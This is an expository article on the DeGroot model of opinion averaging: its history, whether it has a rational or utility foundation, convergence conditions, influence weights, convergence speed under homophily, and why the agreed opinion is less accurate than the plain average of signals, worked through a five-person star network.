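# The DeGroot model of opinion averaging and whether it can be called rational

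## The averaging rule and the question of its rationality

The DeGroot model is a mathematical model of how opinions change among people who listen to one another. Each person starts with an opinion expressed as a number, such as a price estimate or the probability of an event. In every round, each person replaces that number with a weighted average of their own last opinion and those of the people they listen to, using weights that never change. Under mild conditions, everyone's opinions converge to the same value, which depends more on some people's starting opinions than on others'. Economists, sociologists and control engineers use the model, which is named after the American statistician Morris H. DeGroot.

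The model is popular largely because it is easy to compute. But the modeller assumes that people average their opinions, without giving them a reason to. Whether a sensible person in their position would do so is a separate question.

### The model

Suppose n people want to estimate an unknown quantity θ, called the state, such as the long-run profitability of a company. Before anyone talks, each person receives a signal, which is noisy private information about the state. In the simplest version, each signal is θ plus a random error, and the errors are independent with mean zero. Person i's signal is also their starting opinion, pᵢ(0), where the number in brackets counts rounds.

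A network records who listens to whom. Listening can be one-way, as when people read a columnist who has never heard of them. In the weight matrix T, the entry Tᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j. No entry is negative, and every row sums to 1, so *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes the weights as a finite resource that each person divides up. The entry Tᵢᵢ is the share a person keeps for their own last opinion, from 0 for someone who takes their view entirely from others to 1 for someone who never changes their mind.

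The DeGroot rule is then

pᵢ(t) = Tᵢ₁p₁(t−1) + Tᵢ₂p₂(t−1) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t−1)

for every person i and every round t. Stacking the n opinions into one column shortens this to p(t) = T p(t−1). Since T stays the same, p(t) = Tᵗp(0), which means that the starting opinions and the weights settle everything that follows. No news about the state arrives after the start. An average also cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls.

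In a star network of five people, one person, the centre, exchanges opinions with the four others, A, B, C and D, who do not hear each other. Everyone gives equal weight to their own opinion and each opinion they hear. The centre therefore gives each of the five opinions a weight of one fifth, while A, B, C and D each give a weight of one half to their own opinion and one half to the centre's.

| Person | Weight on centre | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on D | Starting opinion | After one round |
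|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 60 | 50 |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 52.5 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 55 | 57.5 |

The centre's new opinion is (60 + 40 + 45 + 50 + 55)/5 = 50. A moves to (40 + 60)/2 = 50, B to 52.5, C to 55 and D to 57.5. The group's average opinion rises from 50 to 53 in one round because the centre's 60 has a weight of one half in four other people's new opinions. Each of their opinions affects only one other person, the centre, with a weight of one fifth.

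### Where the rule came from

Psychologists had the rule before statisticians did, and the social psychologist John R. P. French published an early version in 1956. He wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to move a group's opinion. In his version, everyone moves to the unweighted mean of the opinions they hear, including their own. The star is an example of French's model.

French derived the mean by reasoning about forces, and the mathematician Frank Harary restates that reasoning in a chapter of Cartwright (1959), *Studies in Social Power*. Anyone who has power over a person pulls that person towards their own opinion, with a strength proportional to the gap between the two opinions. The person's existing opinion pulls back in the same way. In one unit of time the person moves to the point where the pulls cancel. For the centre of the star, that point is 50. There,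 A and B pull downwards with strengths 10 and 5, D and the centre's own former opinion pull upwards with strengths 5 and 10, and C, who already holds 50, exerts no pull.

French stated conditions under which a group reaches agreement but did not prove them. Harary corrected and proved them. He also pointed out that successive opinions follow the same arithmetic as a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random among a set of positions with fixed probabilities. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey for mathematicians, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) describe DeGroot's contribution in similar terms, as applying standard results about Markov processes to a social setting.

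In *Reaching a Consensus*, DeGroot (1974) considered a committee whose members each hold their own probability distribution for some unknown quantity and need a common one. He described how they might reach one by repeatedly pooling their distributions, and he worked out which distribution it would be. The model also covers members who each offer a single estimate, as the five people in the star do. DeGroot let the weights be any shares that sum to 1, whereas French had everyone weight equally.

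Proskurnikov and Tempo trace this line of work back to a game, a betting pool on horse races. Earlier authors had defined a group's consensus as the pool's Nash equilibrium, a set of bets from which no bettor can gain by departing alone. Finding that equilibrium means solving an optimisation problem, which a later proposal replaced with a simple weighted average. DeGroot turned the average into a step that each member repeats independently, without anyone needing to know the opinions of the whole group. The bettors had money at stake, but the procedure in its familiar form involves no stakes.

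Economists took up the rule from 2003, beginning with *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003). The paper models people with persuasion bias, who treat repeated information as if it were new. In the star, A's second-round opinion draws on the centre's 50, which already reflects A's own 40, and a person with persuasion bias counts that 40 again. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a person's influence on the group therefore depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are. In this new interpretation of the averaging, people want the right answer but make a mistake in reaching it, whereas French's people respond to forces and DeGroot's committee needs to agree.

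### Behaviour, accuracy and rationality

Discussions of the rule often conflate three questions: whether people follow it, whether the opinion they reach is accurate, and whether following it is rational. Answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

*Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper by Abramson, describes an early test of whether people follow the DeGroot rule. In this 1978 experiment by Moskowitz and Bajgier, subjects gave repeated probability assessments of quantities such as the percentage of Purdue students on academic probation. Some did so in a panel discussion and others in a Delphi group, where members answer separately and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The rule with constant weights did not appear to predict either process. The weights shifted toward members with narrower distributions and tended to settle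 only after several rounds. Models that tied each member's weight to the narrowness of their distribution predicted considerably better. Those models still used weights, so the result counts against constant weights more than against averaging. Later experimenters have also stopped assuming that everyone learns in the same way. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2022) studies groups in which some people reason by the laws of probability and others follow the majority of their neighbours' last guesses.

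The accuracy of the result depends on how close the final opinion is to the state, regardless of anyone's motives. The natural benchmark is the efficient estimate, the most accurate estimate that anyone could make from all the signals together. When the signals are independent and equally reliable, this is their plain average, which is 50 in the star. Mossel and Tamuz judge every model they survey as a statistical procedure for estimating the state, though they admit that the idea of a true state is a little artificial for some of the models.

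Whether the behaviour is rational depends on what each person wants and knows when they choose. Accuracy is a poor guide. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which fully rational people who see only each other's choices often all settle on the wrong one, although the group as a whole has enough information to choose correctly. A large crowd of people who average without thinking, meanwhile, can land close to the truth if no single member has much influence. Wolitzky (2022) notes in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, a lecture at MIT, that the rule may also describe changes in something that is not quite a belief, such as a taste for one product over another. Tastes cannot be accurate or inaccurate, but one can still ask whether a person has any reason to adopt their friends' tastes.

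### What a utility foundation is

When economists call a behaviour rational, they usually mean that it has a utility foundation, which shows that the behaviour is people's best choice under stated assumptions about what they want and know.

Here is a simple case. A person must report an estimate a of the state θ and pays a penalty equal to the squared error, (a − θ)². They do not know θ, but they have beliefs about it, with mean E[θ] and variance Var(θ). Their expected penalty is

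E[(a − θ)²] = Var(θ) + (a − E[θ])².

The report has no effect on Var(θ), and (a − E[θ])² is zero exactly when the report equals the mean, so the person reports the mean of their beliefs. Suppose they think the state is 40 with probability 3/4 and 60 with probability 1/4. Reporting the mean, 45, gives an average loss of 75, while reporting 40 or 50 gives an average loss of 100.

The best report depends on the stated aim. If the penalty were the size of the error instead of its square, the same person with the same beliefs would do best to report 40. Abramson describes a similar device for probabilities, the quadratic score, which rewards a forecaster according to the report and the event that occurs. Its expected value is highest when forecasters report the probabilities they believe, so expected utility justifies honest reporting under that score.

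The DeGroot rule gives a weight matrix and an instruction to multiply by it, but it doesn't specify what people want or what they think their neighbours' opinions are based on. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast the economic approach with models of this kind, which rest on "mechanistic assumptions" about updating. French's forces yield the mean, but they don't supply a goal either, since moving to the point where the forces cancel does not in itself gain a person anything.

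The first round of averaging in the star can be justified. If everyone is penalized by the squared error of their report, the signals are independent and equally reliable, and nobody knows anything else about the state, then each person's best report is the plain average of the signals they have heard, as the table shows. The aim of minimizing this penalty does not justify the second round. By then the centre has heard all five signals and has nothing left to learn, since the others' new opinions are mixtures of signals it already has. Under the rule it still averages again with the same weights, which moves its opinion away from 50.

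*Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) reports that critics fault the model for its "lack of canonical foundations". It also describes a setting in which rational inference leads to averaging. The state keeps changing, people keep receiving new signals, and each person's best estimate is a weighted average of their neighbours' estimates and their own new signal. The weights are constant because the environment is statistically the same in every period. They result from people's inferences about what their neighbours know, whereas the DeGroot model assumes its weights from the start. Other researchers have tried to justify DeGroot's rule as statistical inference by people who overlook repeated information, as the result of a wish to agree with one's neighbours, or as a rule chosen for its accuracy.

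### Heuristic and Bayesian models

Most models of social learning are either heuristic or Bayesian. In a heuristic model, people follow a simple procedure that the modeller specifies. The DeGroot rule is the best-known example on networks. In a Bayesian model, the modeller specifies the state of the world, the signals people receive and what they want, and then works out what they do. These people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and have a correct model of where other people's opinions come from.

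The two families differ in where the behaviour comes from. In the basic model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong at the outset, and a person earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Each person has a private signal that is right more often than not, and sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals. The first person follows their signal. The second does the same if their signal agrees with the first choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third person should adopt too, even with a signal against it. When signals are right two times in three, adopting is still correct with probability 5/9. Everyone afterwards faces the same calculation and also copies. Both the copying and the risk that the whole line copies a mistake follow from the payoffs and probabilities,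 without being assumed.

Wolitzky calls Bayesian models the "gold standard" for understanding rational learning and considers them good models of how people should learn, but he is more cautious about whether people do learn that way. The calculations become very hard outside simple examples. On a network, a Bayesian agent has to work out which signals lie behind each opinion and which of them they have already counted, which requires knowing who listens to whom. A heuristic can serve as a rough approximation to Bayesian learning, or as a better description of people who are less rational. Wolitzky thinks repeated averaging typically has no good basis in rational learning but is still useful.

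Mossel and Tamuz observe that each side defends itself by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler assumption. Defenders of heuristics argue that assuming people follow a simpler procedure is a weaker assumption, because it requires less of them. Bayesians reply that a modeller who may pick any procedure has too much freedom to "reverse engineer" the result they want, so the simpler assumption is only that people are rational. The behaviour that follows from this assumption, however, can be extremely complicated.

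Both have a point, and the star shows the freedom that worries the Bayesians. If the centre gives its own opinion a weight of one half instead of one fifth, and splits the rest equally among the others, its first-round opinion is 53.75 instead of 50. Other weights could produce any number from 40 to 60. Bayesian modellers also make choices, about the signals and about what people know of the network, but those choices fix the centre's answer. A utility foundation for averaging would meet the Bayesian complaint, because the weights would then follow from what people want and know, and a modeller could no longer choose them to suit the answer.

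## How repeated averaging reaches agreement, and whose opinion counts most

After one round of the DeGroot rule, the five people in the star still disagree, so they average again. The table shows their opinions over five rounds, with the gap between the highest and lowest in the last column.

| Round | Centre | A | B | C | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 20 |
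| 1 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 53 | 50 | 51.25 | 52.5 | 53.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 52.13 | 52.75 | 53.38 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 52.37 | 51.8 | 52.11 | 52.43 | 52.74 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 52.29 | 52.09 | 52.24 | 52.4 | 52.55 | 0.47 |
| Long run | 52.31 | 52.31 | 52.31 | 52.31 | 52.31 | 0 |

The five opinions converge to about 52.3, which is 2.3 above the efficient estimate of 50. Explaining why they agree at all is separate from explaining why they agree on that number, and it takes more care than it seems to.

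### Why the gap closes, and when it does not

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give a short reason to expect agreement. Suppose the network is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of listening leads from any person to any other. In the star, for example, A hears D through the centre. As long as people disagree, somebody with the lowest opinion must be listening to somebody with a higher one, and somebody with the highest opinion to somebody with a lower one. Averaging pulls the lowest opinion up and the highest down, so the gap between them shrinks.

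This argument is nearly a proof, but it fails in some cases. Suppose two people each adopt the other's opinion completely, so the weight matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. If they start at 40 and 60, they hold 60 and 40 after one round, 40 and 60 after two, and so on forever. The person with the lower opinion always listens to someone with a higher one, as the argument requires, but the higher opinion falls as the lower one rises, so the gap stays at 20.

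The star does the same if nobody gives weight to their own opinion. The centre moves to the mean of the other four, 47.5, while all four adopt the centre's 60. They swap these two values in every later round. Any network made up of two camps that each listen only to the other behaves this way. *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (Golub and Jackson, 2011) states that opinions converge whenever a network of mutual links is connected. The star without self-weights is connected, but its opinions never converge, so the statement needs a further condition, which Golub and Jackson's 2007 paper includes.

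The condition is aperiodicity. A cycle is a route along listening links that ends where it began, and its length is the number of links in it. A network is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. The network of two people who swap opinions is not aperiodic, because all its cycles have even length. If either person gives any weight to their own last opinion, the network gains a cycle of length 1 and becomes aperiodic. One such person is enough in a strongly connected group of any size.

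Agreement does not require self-weight, though. In an example from the 2007 paper, person 1 splits their attention equally between persons 2 and 3, person 2 listens only to person 1, and person 3 listens only to person 2. The three people still reach agreement, because the network has cycles of length 2 (from 1 to 2 and back) and length 3 (from 1 to 3 to 2 and back), and only 1 divides both lengths.

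The endless swap also depends on both people updating at the same time. If they took turns, the first to update would adopt the other's opinion, and they would agree immediately. Real people probably don't trade opinions forever, so aperiodicity is best seen as a technical condition that rules out an artefact of simultaneous updating. Strong connectedness, by contrast, is a substantive assumption about who listens to whom.

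### Tracing an opinion back to its sources

A full proof has to follow opinions over several rounds at once. For example, half of A's opinion after two rounds comes from A's own opinion in round 1, which was half A's signal and half the centre's. The other half comes from the centre's opinion in round 1, which was one fifth of each person's signal. In total, A's opinion consists of 7/20 of the centre's signal, 7/20 of A's own, and 1/10 each of those of B, C and D. This gives 21 + 14 + 4.5 + 5 + 5.5 = 50, which agrees with the table.

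The same shares describe a random walk. A walker starts at A and at each step moves to one of the people the current person listens to (possibly staying put), with probabilities equal to that person's shares of attention. The walker moves from listener to source, opposite to the flow of opinion. After two steps the walker is at the centre with probability 7/20, at A with probability 7/20, and at each of the others with probability 1/10. A person's opinion after t rounds equals the signal found, on average, by a walker who starts at that person and takes t steps. Mossel and Tamuz base their whole analysis of the model on this identity.

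The proof of agreement has three steps.

1. If the network is strongly connected and aperiodic, there is some number of steps k in which the walker can get from any person to any other. From any starting point, the walker can tour the whole group and return home, adding extra laps of any cycle met on the way. Since no number greater than 1 divides all the cycle lengths, the laps can make up any total that is large enough. The walker can therefore return home in any large enough number of steps, and reaching somebody else takes only a few more. In the star, k = 2 will do. For the two people who swap, no k works, because the walker is always at home after an even number of steps and always away after an odd number.

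2. Let δ be the smallest of these k-step probabilities, which is greater than zero. Let H be the highest opinion in the group at some moment and L the lowest. After k more rounds, every opinion is a weighted average of all the opinions at that moment, with a weight of at least δ on H and at least δ on L. Nobody can then be above (1 − δ)H + δL or below (1 − δ)L + δH. The new gap is therefore at most (1 − 2δ)(H − L).

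3. The same reduction applies to the next k rounds, and the next, so the gap goes to zero. Since the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls, the two meet at a fixed number. They cannot drift together without settling.

In the star, δ is 1/10, so the proof guarantees that the gap falls by at least a fifth every two rounds. The gap actually falls by about four fifths in the first two rounds and by three quarters every two rounds after that. The guarantee is weak because it uses only the smallest weight.

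Conversely, a strongly connected network that is not aperiodic fails to converge for some starting opinions and, as Proskurnikov and Tempo note, for almost all of them. They also point out that convergence depends only on who listens to whom. As long as the same weights stay above zero, their sizes affect how soon a group agrees and on what, but not whether it agrees.

The argument does not require an opinion to be a single number. In *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, Golub (2026) lets opinions be estimates, probability distributions or descriptions of how someone pronounces a word. The rule averages each component separately, and each component converges, so DeGroot's committee members end up with one shared probability distribution.

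### Influence weights

The agreed opinion is an average of everyone's signals, weighted by influence. In the random walk, person i's influence weight sᵢ is the probability that the walker is at i after a very long time. This probability does not depend on where the walker started, which is equivalent to everyone ending up with the same opinion.

In the 2007 paper, Golub and Jackson derive these weights without following the walker at all. Write s for the row of influence weights, so that the agreed opinion is s p(0). Now let one round pass. Opinions have become T p(0), but the group is still heading for the same agreement. Somebody who arrived at this point and took the current opinions for the starting ones would work out the agreed opinion as s T p(0). The two answers must be equal whatever the starting opinions were, and this is possible only if

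s = sT.

Written out for one person j, the equation is

sⱼ = s₁T₁ⱼ + s₂T₂ⱼ + … + sₙTₙⱼ.

A person's influence is the sum, over everyone who listens to them, of the listener's own influence times the share of attention that the listener gives them. This means s is a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1, a row of numbers that multiplication by T leaves unchanged. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees that a strongly connected network has exactly one such row of weights adding up to 1, and that all the weights are positive. Influence is therefore well defined even though each person's influence depends on other people's. Golub compares the equation to popularity at school, where the popular pupils are the ones other popular pupils pay attention to.

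For the star, let c be the centre's influence and ℓ the influence of each of the other four. A gets attention from the centre (a share of one fifth) and from A (a share of one half), so ℓ = c/5 + ℓ/2, which gives ℓ = 2c/5. Since c + 4ℓ = 1, the centre's influence is 5/13, or about 38%, and each of the others has 2/13, or about 15%. The agreed opinion is

(5 × 60 + 2 × 40 + 2 × 45 + 2 × 50 + 2 × 55)/13 = 680/13 ≈ 52.3.

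The equation s = sT also means that one weighted sum of the opinions never changes. In every row of the table, five times the centre's opinion plus twice each of the others comes to 680, apart from rounding. The plain average does change, rising in the first round and then oscillating towards 52.3. The agreed opinion is therefore fixed before the first round, and repeated averaging only brings everyone to it.

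### Mutual links and equal weights

When all links are mutual and everyone gives equal weight to each opinion they use, there is no need to solve any equations. Each person's influence weight is then their degree divided by the sum of everyone's degrees:

sᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

Golub and Jackson credit this formula to DeMarzo and colleagues. To check it, let D be the sum of degrees and suppose that each person i has influence dᵢ/D. Person i divides their attention equally among dᵢ people, so each of those people receives (dᵢ/D) × (1/dᵢ) = 1/D from person i. Because links are mutual, person j has dⱼ listeners and receives 1/D from each, for a total of dⱼ/D, as the formula requires.

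Each listener therefore adds the same amount to a person's influence. The centre of the star is very influential, but it divides its attention five ways, so A gets 5/13 × 1/5 = 1/13 from it. A also gets 2/13 × 1/2 = 1/13 from their own attention to themselves. Having influential listeners gives no extra advantage in this special case, where only the number of listeners counts, but it matters again once people may weight each other unequally.

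The influence weights depend on whether people include their own last opinion in the average. If they do, each person counts as their own neighbour, and the star's degrees are 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2. If they don't, the degrees are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the formula gives the centre 1/2 and each of the others 1/8. Including oneself narrows the gap between the centre and the rest, because adding one to everybody's degree makes the degrees more equal. For a line of three people, Proskurnikov and Tempo include self-weights and find influence weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Without self-weights, they would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

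The second convention brings back the problem of periodicity, since the star without self-weights never settles. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe a standard remedy for random walks, in which the walker stays put with probability one half at every step and otherwise moves as before. This leaves the long-run probabilities unchanged. For opinions, it means that everybody puts half their weight on their own last opinion. The star then agrees on 60/2 + (40 + 45 + 50 + 55)/8 = 53.75, which is halfway between 60 and 47.5, the two values between which the center and the others would otherwise alternate forever.

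Whether people should count their own opinion in the average depends on what the model represents. In their 2011 paper, Golub and Jackson consider it natural to count oneself when people are learning about the state of the world, but not when they are trying to match their neighbours' behaviour, since nobody needs to match themselves. The choice makes almost no difference in the large random networks they study, but in a group of five it moves the agreed opinion by nearly one and a half points.

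With unequal weights, degree is no longer a reliable guide to influence. The 2007 paper describes a more general star, where the centre gives a total share a of its attention to the others, each of the others gives a share b to the centre, and everyone keeps the rest for themselves. The centre's influence is b/(a + b). The star above has a = 4/5 and b = 1/2, so its centre again has influence 5/13. If the centre and the others paid each other very little attention, with a and b both equal to 1/100, the centre's influence would rise to one half. A person gains influence by receiving more attention than they give, even when both amounts are small.

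Indirect attention can matter even more. In another example from the paper, people stand in a line, and each gives a weight of 3/4 to the person ahead and 1/4 to the person behind. The person at the front gives the 3/4 to themselves. Influence then falls by a factor of three with each place in the line. In a long line, the person at the front has about two thirds of all the influence, although only one other person listens to them.

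### How fast opinions converge

In the star, the gap halves in every round after the first. A and D each take half of their new opinion from the centre and half from their own previous opinion. The centre's half is the same for both, so the difference between them halves each round, from 15 to 7.5, then 3.75 and so on. The difference between the centre and the average of the other four shrinks faster. Each round multiplies it by −3/10, so it goes from 12.5 to −3.75, then 1.125. The sign changes because the centre and the others move past each other.

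These factors, 1/2 and −3/10, are eigenvalues of the weight matrix. Each belongs to a pattern of disagreement that a round of averaging shrinks without changing its shape. Complete agreement has eigenvalue 1, because averaging equal opinions changes nothing. The disagreement patterns shrink at different rates, so the slowest to shrink soon makes up nearly all of the remaining disagreement. The speed of convergence therefore depends on the second eigenvalue, λ₂, which is the largest in absolute value after 1.

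After t rounds the remaining disagreement is roughly proportional to |λ₂|ᵗ, so reducing it to a fraction ε of its original size takes about log(1/ε)/log(1/|λ₂|) rounds. With λ₂ = 1/2, as in the star, disagreement falls below 1% of its original size in seven rounds. Halving it takes between six and seven rounds with λ₂ = 0.9, and 69 with λ₂ = 0.99. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, gives the same dependence on 1/log(1/|λ₂|) for groups in which everyone updates at once. Researchers now routinely use both eigenvalue results. For example, *Assessing performance tradeoffs in hierarchical organizations using a diffusive coupling model* (2026) uses the left eigenvector to find what an organisation will agree on, and the second eigenvalue to find how long it will take.

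An eigenvalue can be close to 1 in size for two reasons. If it is close to −1, the network is close to having two camps that swap opinions. For example, if two people swap opinions each round, except that one keeps a weight of 1/10 on their own, the eigenvalue is −0.9, and after ten rounds they are still 7 points apart, having changed places ten times. If it is close to +1, which is the important case for real societies, the network is close to splitting into separate groups.

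### Groups that barely listen to each other

People tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, consider a person with nine friends of their own type and one friend of another type. If the two types start out disagreeing, only a tenth of what this person hears comes from the other side. Suppose two such groups of equal size have average opinions of 40 and 60. One round of averaging brings them to 42 and 58, and every later round also multiplies the difference by 0.8. If everyone doubled their number of friends but kept the same proportions, the groups would converge at the same rate, since a tenth of the influence would still come from outside.

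The 2011 paper turns this example into a theorem about large random networks in which the chance of a link depends on the groups to which the two people belong. With m groups of equal size, let p_s be the chance of a link within a group, p_d the chance of a link between groups, and p the average chance. The measure of homophily is

h = (p_s − p_d)/(mp),

which is 0 if people ignore type and 1 if they never link outside their group. In the example of the nine friends it is 0.8, the factor by which the difference shrinks. Golub and Jackson prove that in a network of n people with enough links, the number of rounds to consensus is within about a factor of two of log(n)/log(1/h). For a thousand people the formula gives 31 rounds when h is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.5. The consensus it refers to is a demanding one, since the permitted distance from the final opinion shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

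Apart from the size of the whole group, the speed of agreement therefore depends almost entirely on homophily, and the number of links per person hardly matters once it is above a low threshold. The proof also shows that each subgroup typically reaches its own agreement quickly, and the differences between subgroups then fade slowly. An observer at the intermediate stage would see two or more settled camps and might easily think they were permanent.

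Golub and Jackson tested the prediction on the friendship networks of more than eighty American high schools and found that convergence times varied with homophily as expected. They calculated these times by applying the rule to the networks, so the results support the mathematics but don't show whether the pupils average their opinions. The paper's motivating example does concern actual beliefs. In an American poll in October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Sixteen months later the figures were 41% and 7%. Slow averaging between two groups that mostly listen to their own members would produce a similar pattern, but so would two groups that ignored each other completely. The model measures time in rounds of averaging, not months, so two polls are not enough to distinguish the cases.

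Groups that ignore each other completely may never agree, however long they keep averaging. A closed group is a set of people who listen to nobody outside it, and it can be a single stubborn person who gives all their weight to their own opinion. Golub and Jackson show that if every closed group with no smaller closed group inside it is aperiodic, each of these groups settles on its own opinion, and everybody else ends up with a weighted average of those opinions. People outside these groups have no influence in the long run. The whole network agrees, whatever its starting opinions, only if there is exactly one such group.

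Suppose that in the star A stops listening to the centre and holds on to 40. A is now a closed group of one, and the other four, who all hear A directly or through the centre, gradually come down to 40 and settle there. The centre's influence falls from 5/13 to zero, although B, C and D still listen to it. If D also stops listening and stays at 55, the centre, B and C end up at 47.5, halfway between A and D, whatever they believed at the start.

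Permanent disagreement under the DeGroot rule requires at least two groups that are closed to each other. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, people always keep some weight on their own first opinion, so disagreement can last even in a group where everyone hears everyone else.

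## Why the agreed opinion is less accurate than the plain average of all signals

The five people in the star agree on about 52.3, while the plain average of their signals is 50. If the state were 53, the star's answer would be closer, so a single case can't show which estimate is better. We need to compare how far each lies from the state on average, over all the signals the five people might have received.

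### The variance of the agreed opinion

Write eᵢ for the error in person i's signal, so that pᵢ(0) = θ + eᵢ, and suppose that every error has the same variance σ². The influence weights add up to 1, so the agreed opinion is

s₁p₁(0) + … + sₙpₙ(0) = θ + s₁e₁ + … + sₙeₙ.

The errors average out to zero over many draws, so the agreed opinion is right on average whatever the network looks like. Unequal influence makes the group's errors larger without pushing them in either direction. Because the errors are independent, their variances add up, and the variance of the agreed opinion is

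σ²(s₁² + … + sₙ²).

*Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) derives a more general version in which signals can have different variances.

To find the smallest possible value, write each influence weight as 1/n plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so

s₁² + … + sₙ² = 1/n + (s₁ − 1/n)² + … + (sₙ − 1/n)².

The squared deviations are never negative, and they are all zero only when everyone's influence is 1/n. The agreed opinion is then the plain average, with variance σ²/n.

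The squared deviations from equal weights also measure how far the agreed opinion tends to be from the efficient estimate. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, call the distance between the agreed opinion and the plain average the learning gap. In the star it is 2.3, but it would have been zero if the centre's signal had happened to equal the mean of the other four. Averaged over all possible signals, the squared gap is σ² times the sum of squared deviations, which is the variance that the group adds by weighting people unequally.

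The effective number of signals is the number of equally weighted signals that would give an equally accurate estimate. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared influence weights. In the star, that sum is (25 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/169 = 41/169, or about 0.243, compared with 0.2 for the plain average. The agreed opinion is therefore only as accurate as a plain average of about 4.1 signals, although it uses five. If the four outer people ignored the centre's signal and took the plain average of their own, the variance would be 0.25σ², barely higher than the 0.243σ² of the agreed opinion, so the centre's signal adds almost nothing to the group's accuracy.

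The loss would be hard to notice in a single case, because if the errors follow a normal distribution, the star's agreed opinion is closer to the state than the plain average is about 43% of the time. The 21% difference in variance also assumes that the errors are independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of one half, the variance would be 0.62σ² for the agreed opinion and 0.6σ² for the plain average, a difference of under 4%. Most of the error would then be common to everyone, and no choice of weights could remove it.

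Larger stars waste much more of the information in the signals. Kumar (2025), in *Endogenous Network Structures with Precision and Dimension Choices*, calculates that in a star of n people the centre's influence weight is n/(3n − 2) and everyone else's is 2/(3n − 2). With 101 people, the centre has 101/301 of the influence, about a third, and the squared weights sum to 10,601/90,601. The agreed opinion is then only as accurate as a plain average of about 8.5 signals, and the centre's error accounts for 96% of its variance. That equivalent number of signals stays below nine however many people are added to the star.

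Kumar also points out that adding a person can make a group less accurate. In a ring of 100 people who each average their own opinion with those of their two neighbors, everyone has the same influence, so the agreed opinion is as accurate as the average of 100 signals. If a hub who exchanges opinions with all of them joins, the hub's influence weight is 101/501 and everyone else's is 4/501. The agreed opinion is then only as accurate as the average of about 21 signals, because the hub's signal counts about 25 times as much as anyone else's but is no more accurate. In rings of eight people or fewer, the benefit of the extra signal outweighs the harm from the hub's excess influence.

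### When some signals are better than others

If signals differ in quality, the plain average is no longer the efficient estimate. With variance σᵢ² for person i's signal, the variance of the agreed opinion becomes

s₁²σ₁² + … + sₙ²σₙ².

Moving a little influence from person i to person j lowers the variance of the agreed opinion at a rate of 2sᵢσᵢ² and raises it at a rate of 2sⱼσⱼ². Unless the two rates are equal, moving influence one way or the other improves the estimate. At the best weights, sᵢσᵢ² is therefore the same for everyone, so each person's influence is proportional to their precision, 1/σᵢ². Como and colleagues prove that only these weights reach the minimum variance, which is 1 divided by the sum of all the precisions.

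In the star, the centre has 5/13 of the influence and the others have 2/13 each. These weights would be the best ones if the centre's signal were two and a half times as precise as each of the others. The DeGroot rule would then produce the efficient estimate, which would be more accurate than the plain average. If the centre's signal were only half as precise as each of the others, the agreed opinion would have 0.39 times the variance of an outer person's signal. Discarding the centre's signal and averaging the rest would lower that to 0.25 times.

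A well-connected person has too much influence only if they don't know enough to justify it, and there is some reason to expect well-connected people to know more. In Kumar's model, people pay for more precise signals and all want the agreed opinion to be accurate, so more influential people have more reason to pay. If the cost is proportional to one over the signal's standard deviation, the centre of the five-person star chooses a precision about 3.4 times that of the others, which would justify even more influence than it has. This result requires people to know their influence before they gather information, and to care about the group's answer. People whom others follow for their charm, for example, have no particular reason to be well informed.

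### How the same signal counts several times

After the first round, the centre holds the efficient estimate, which no later round can improve. The table tracks the opinions of the centre and A when all signals are equally precise. The last two columns give the effective number of signals behind each opinion.

| Round | Weight of centre's signal in centre's opinion | Weight of centre's signal in A's opinion | Effective signals, centre | Effective signals, A |
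|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 44% | 35% | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 37% | 40% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Long run | 38% | 38% | 4.1 | 4.1 |

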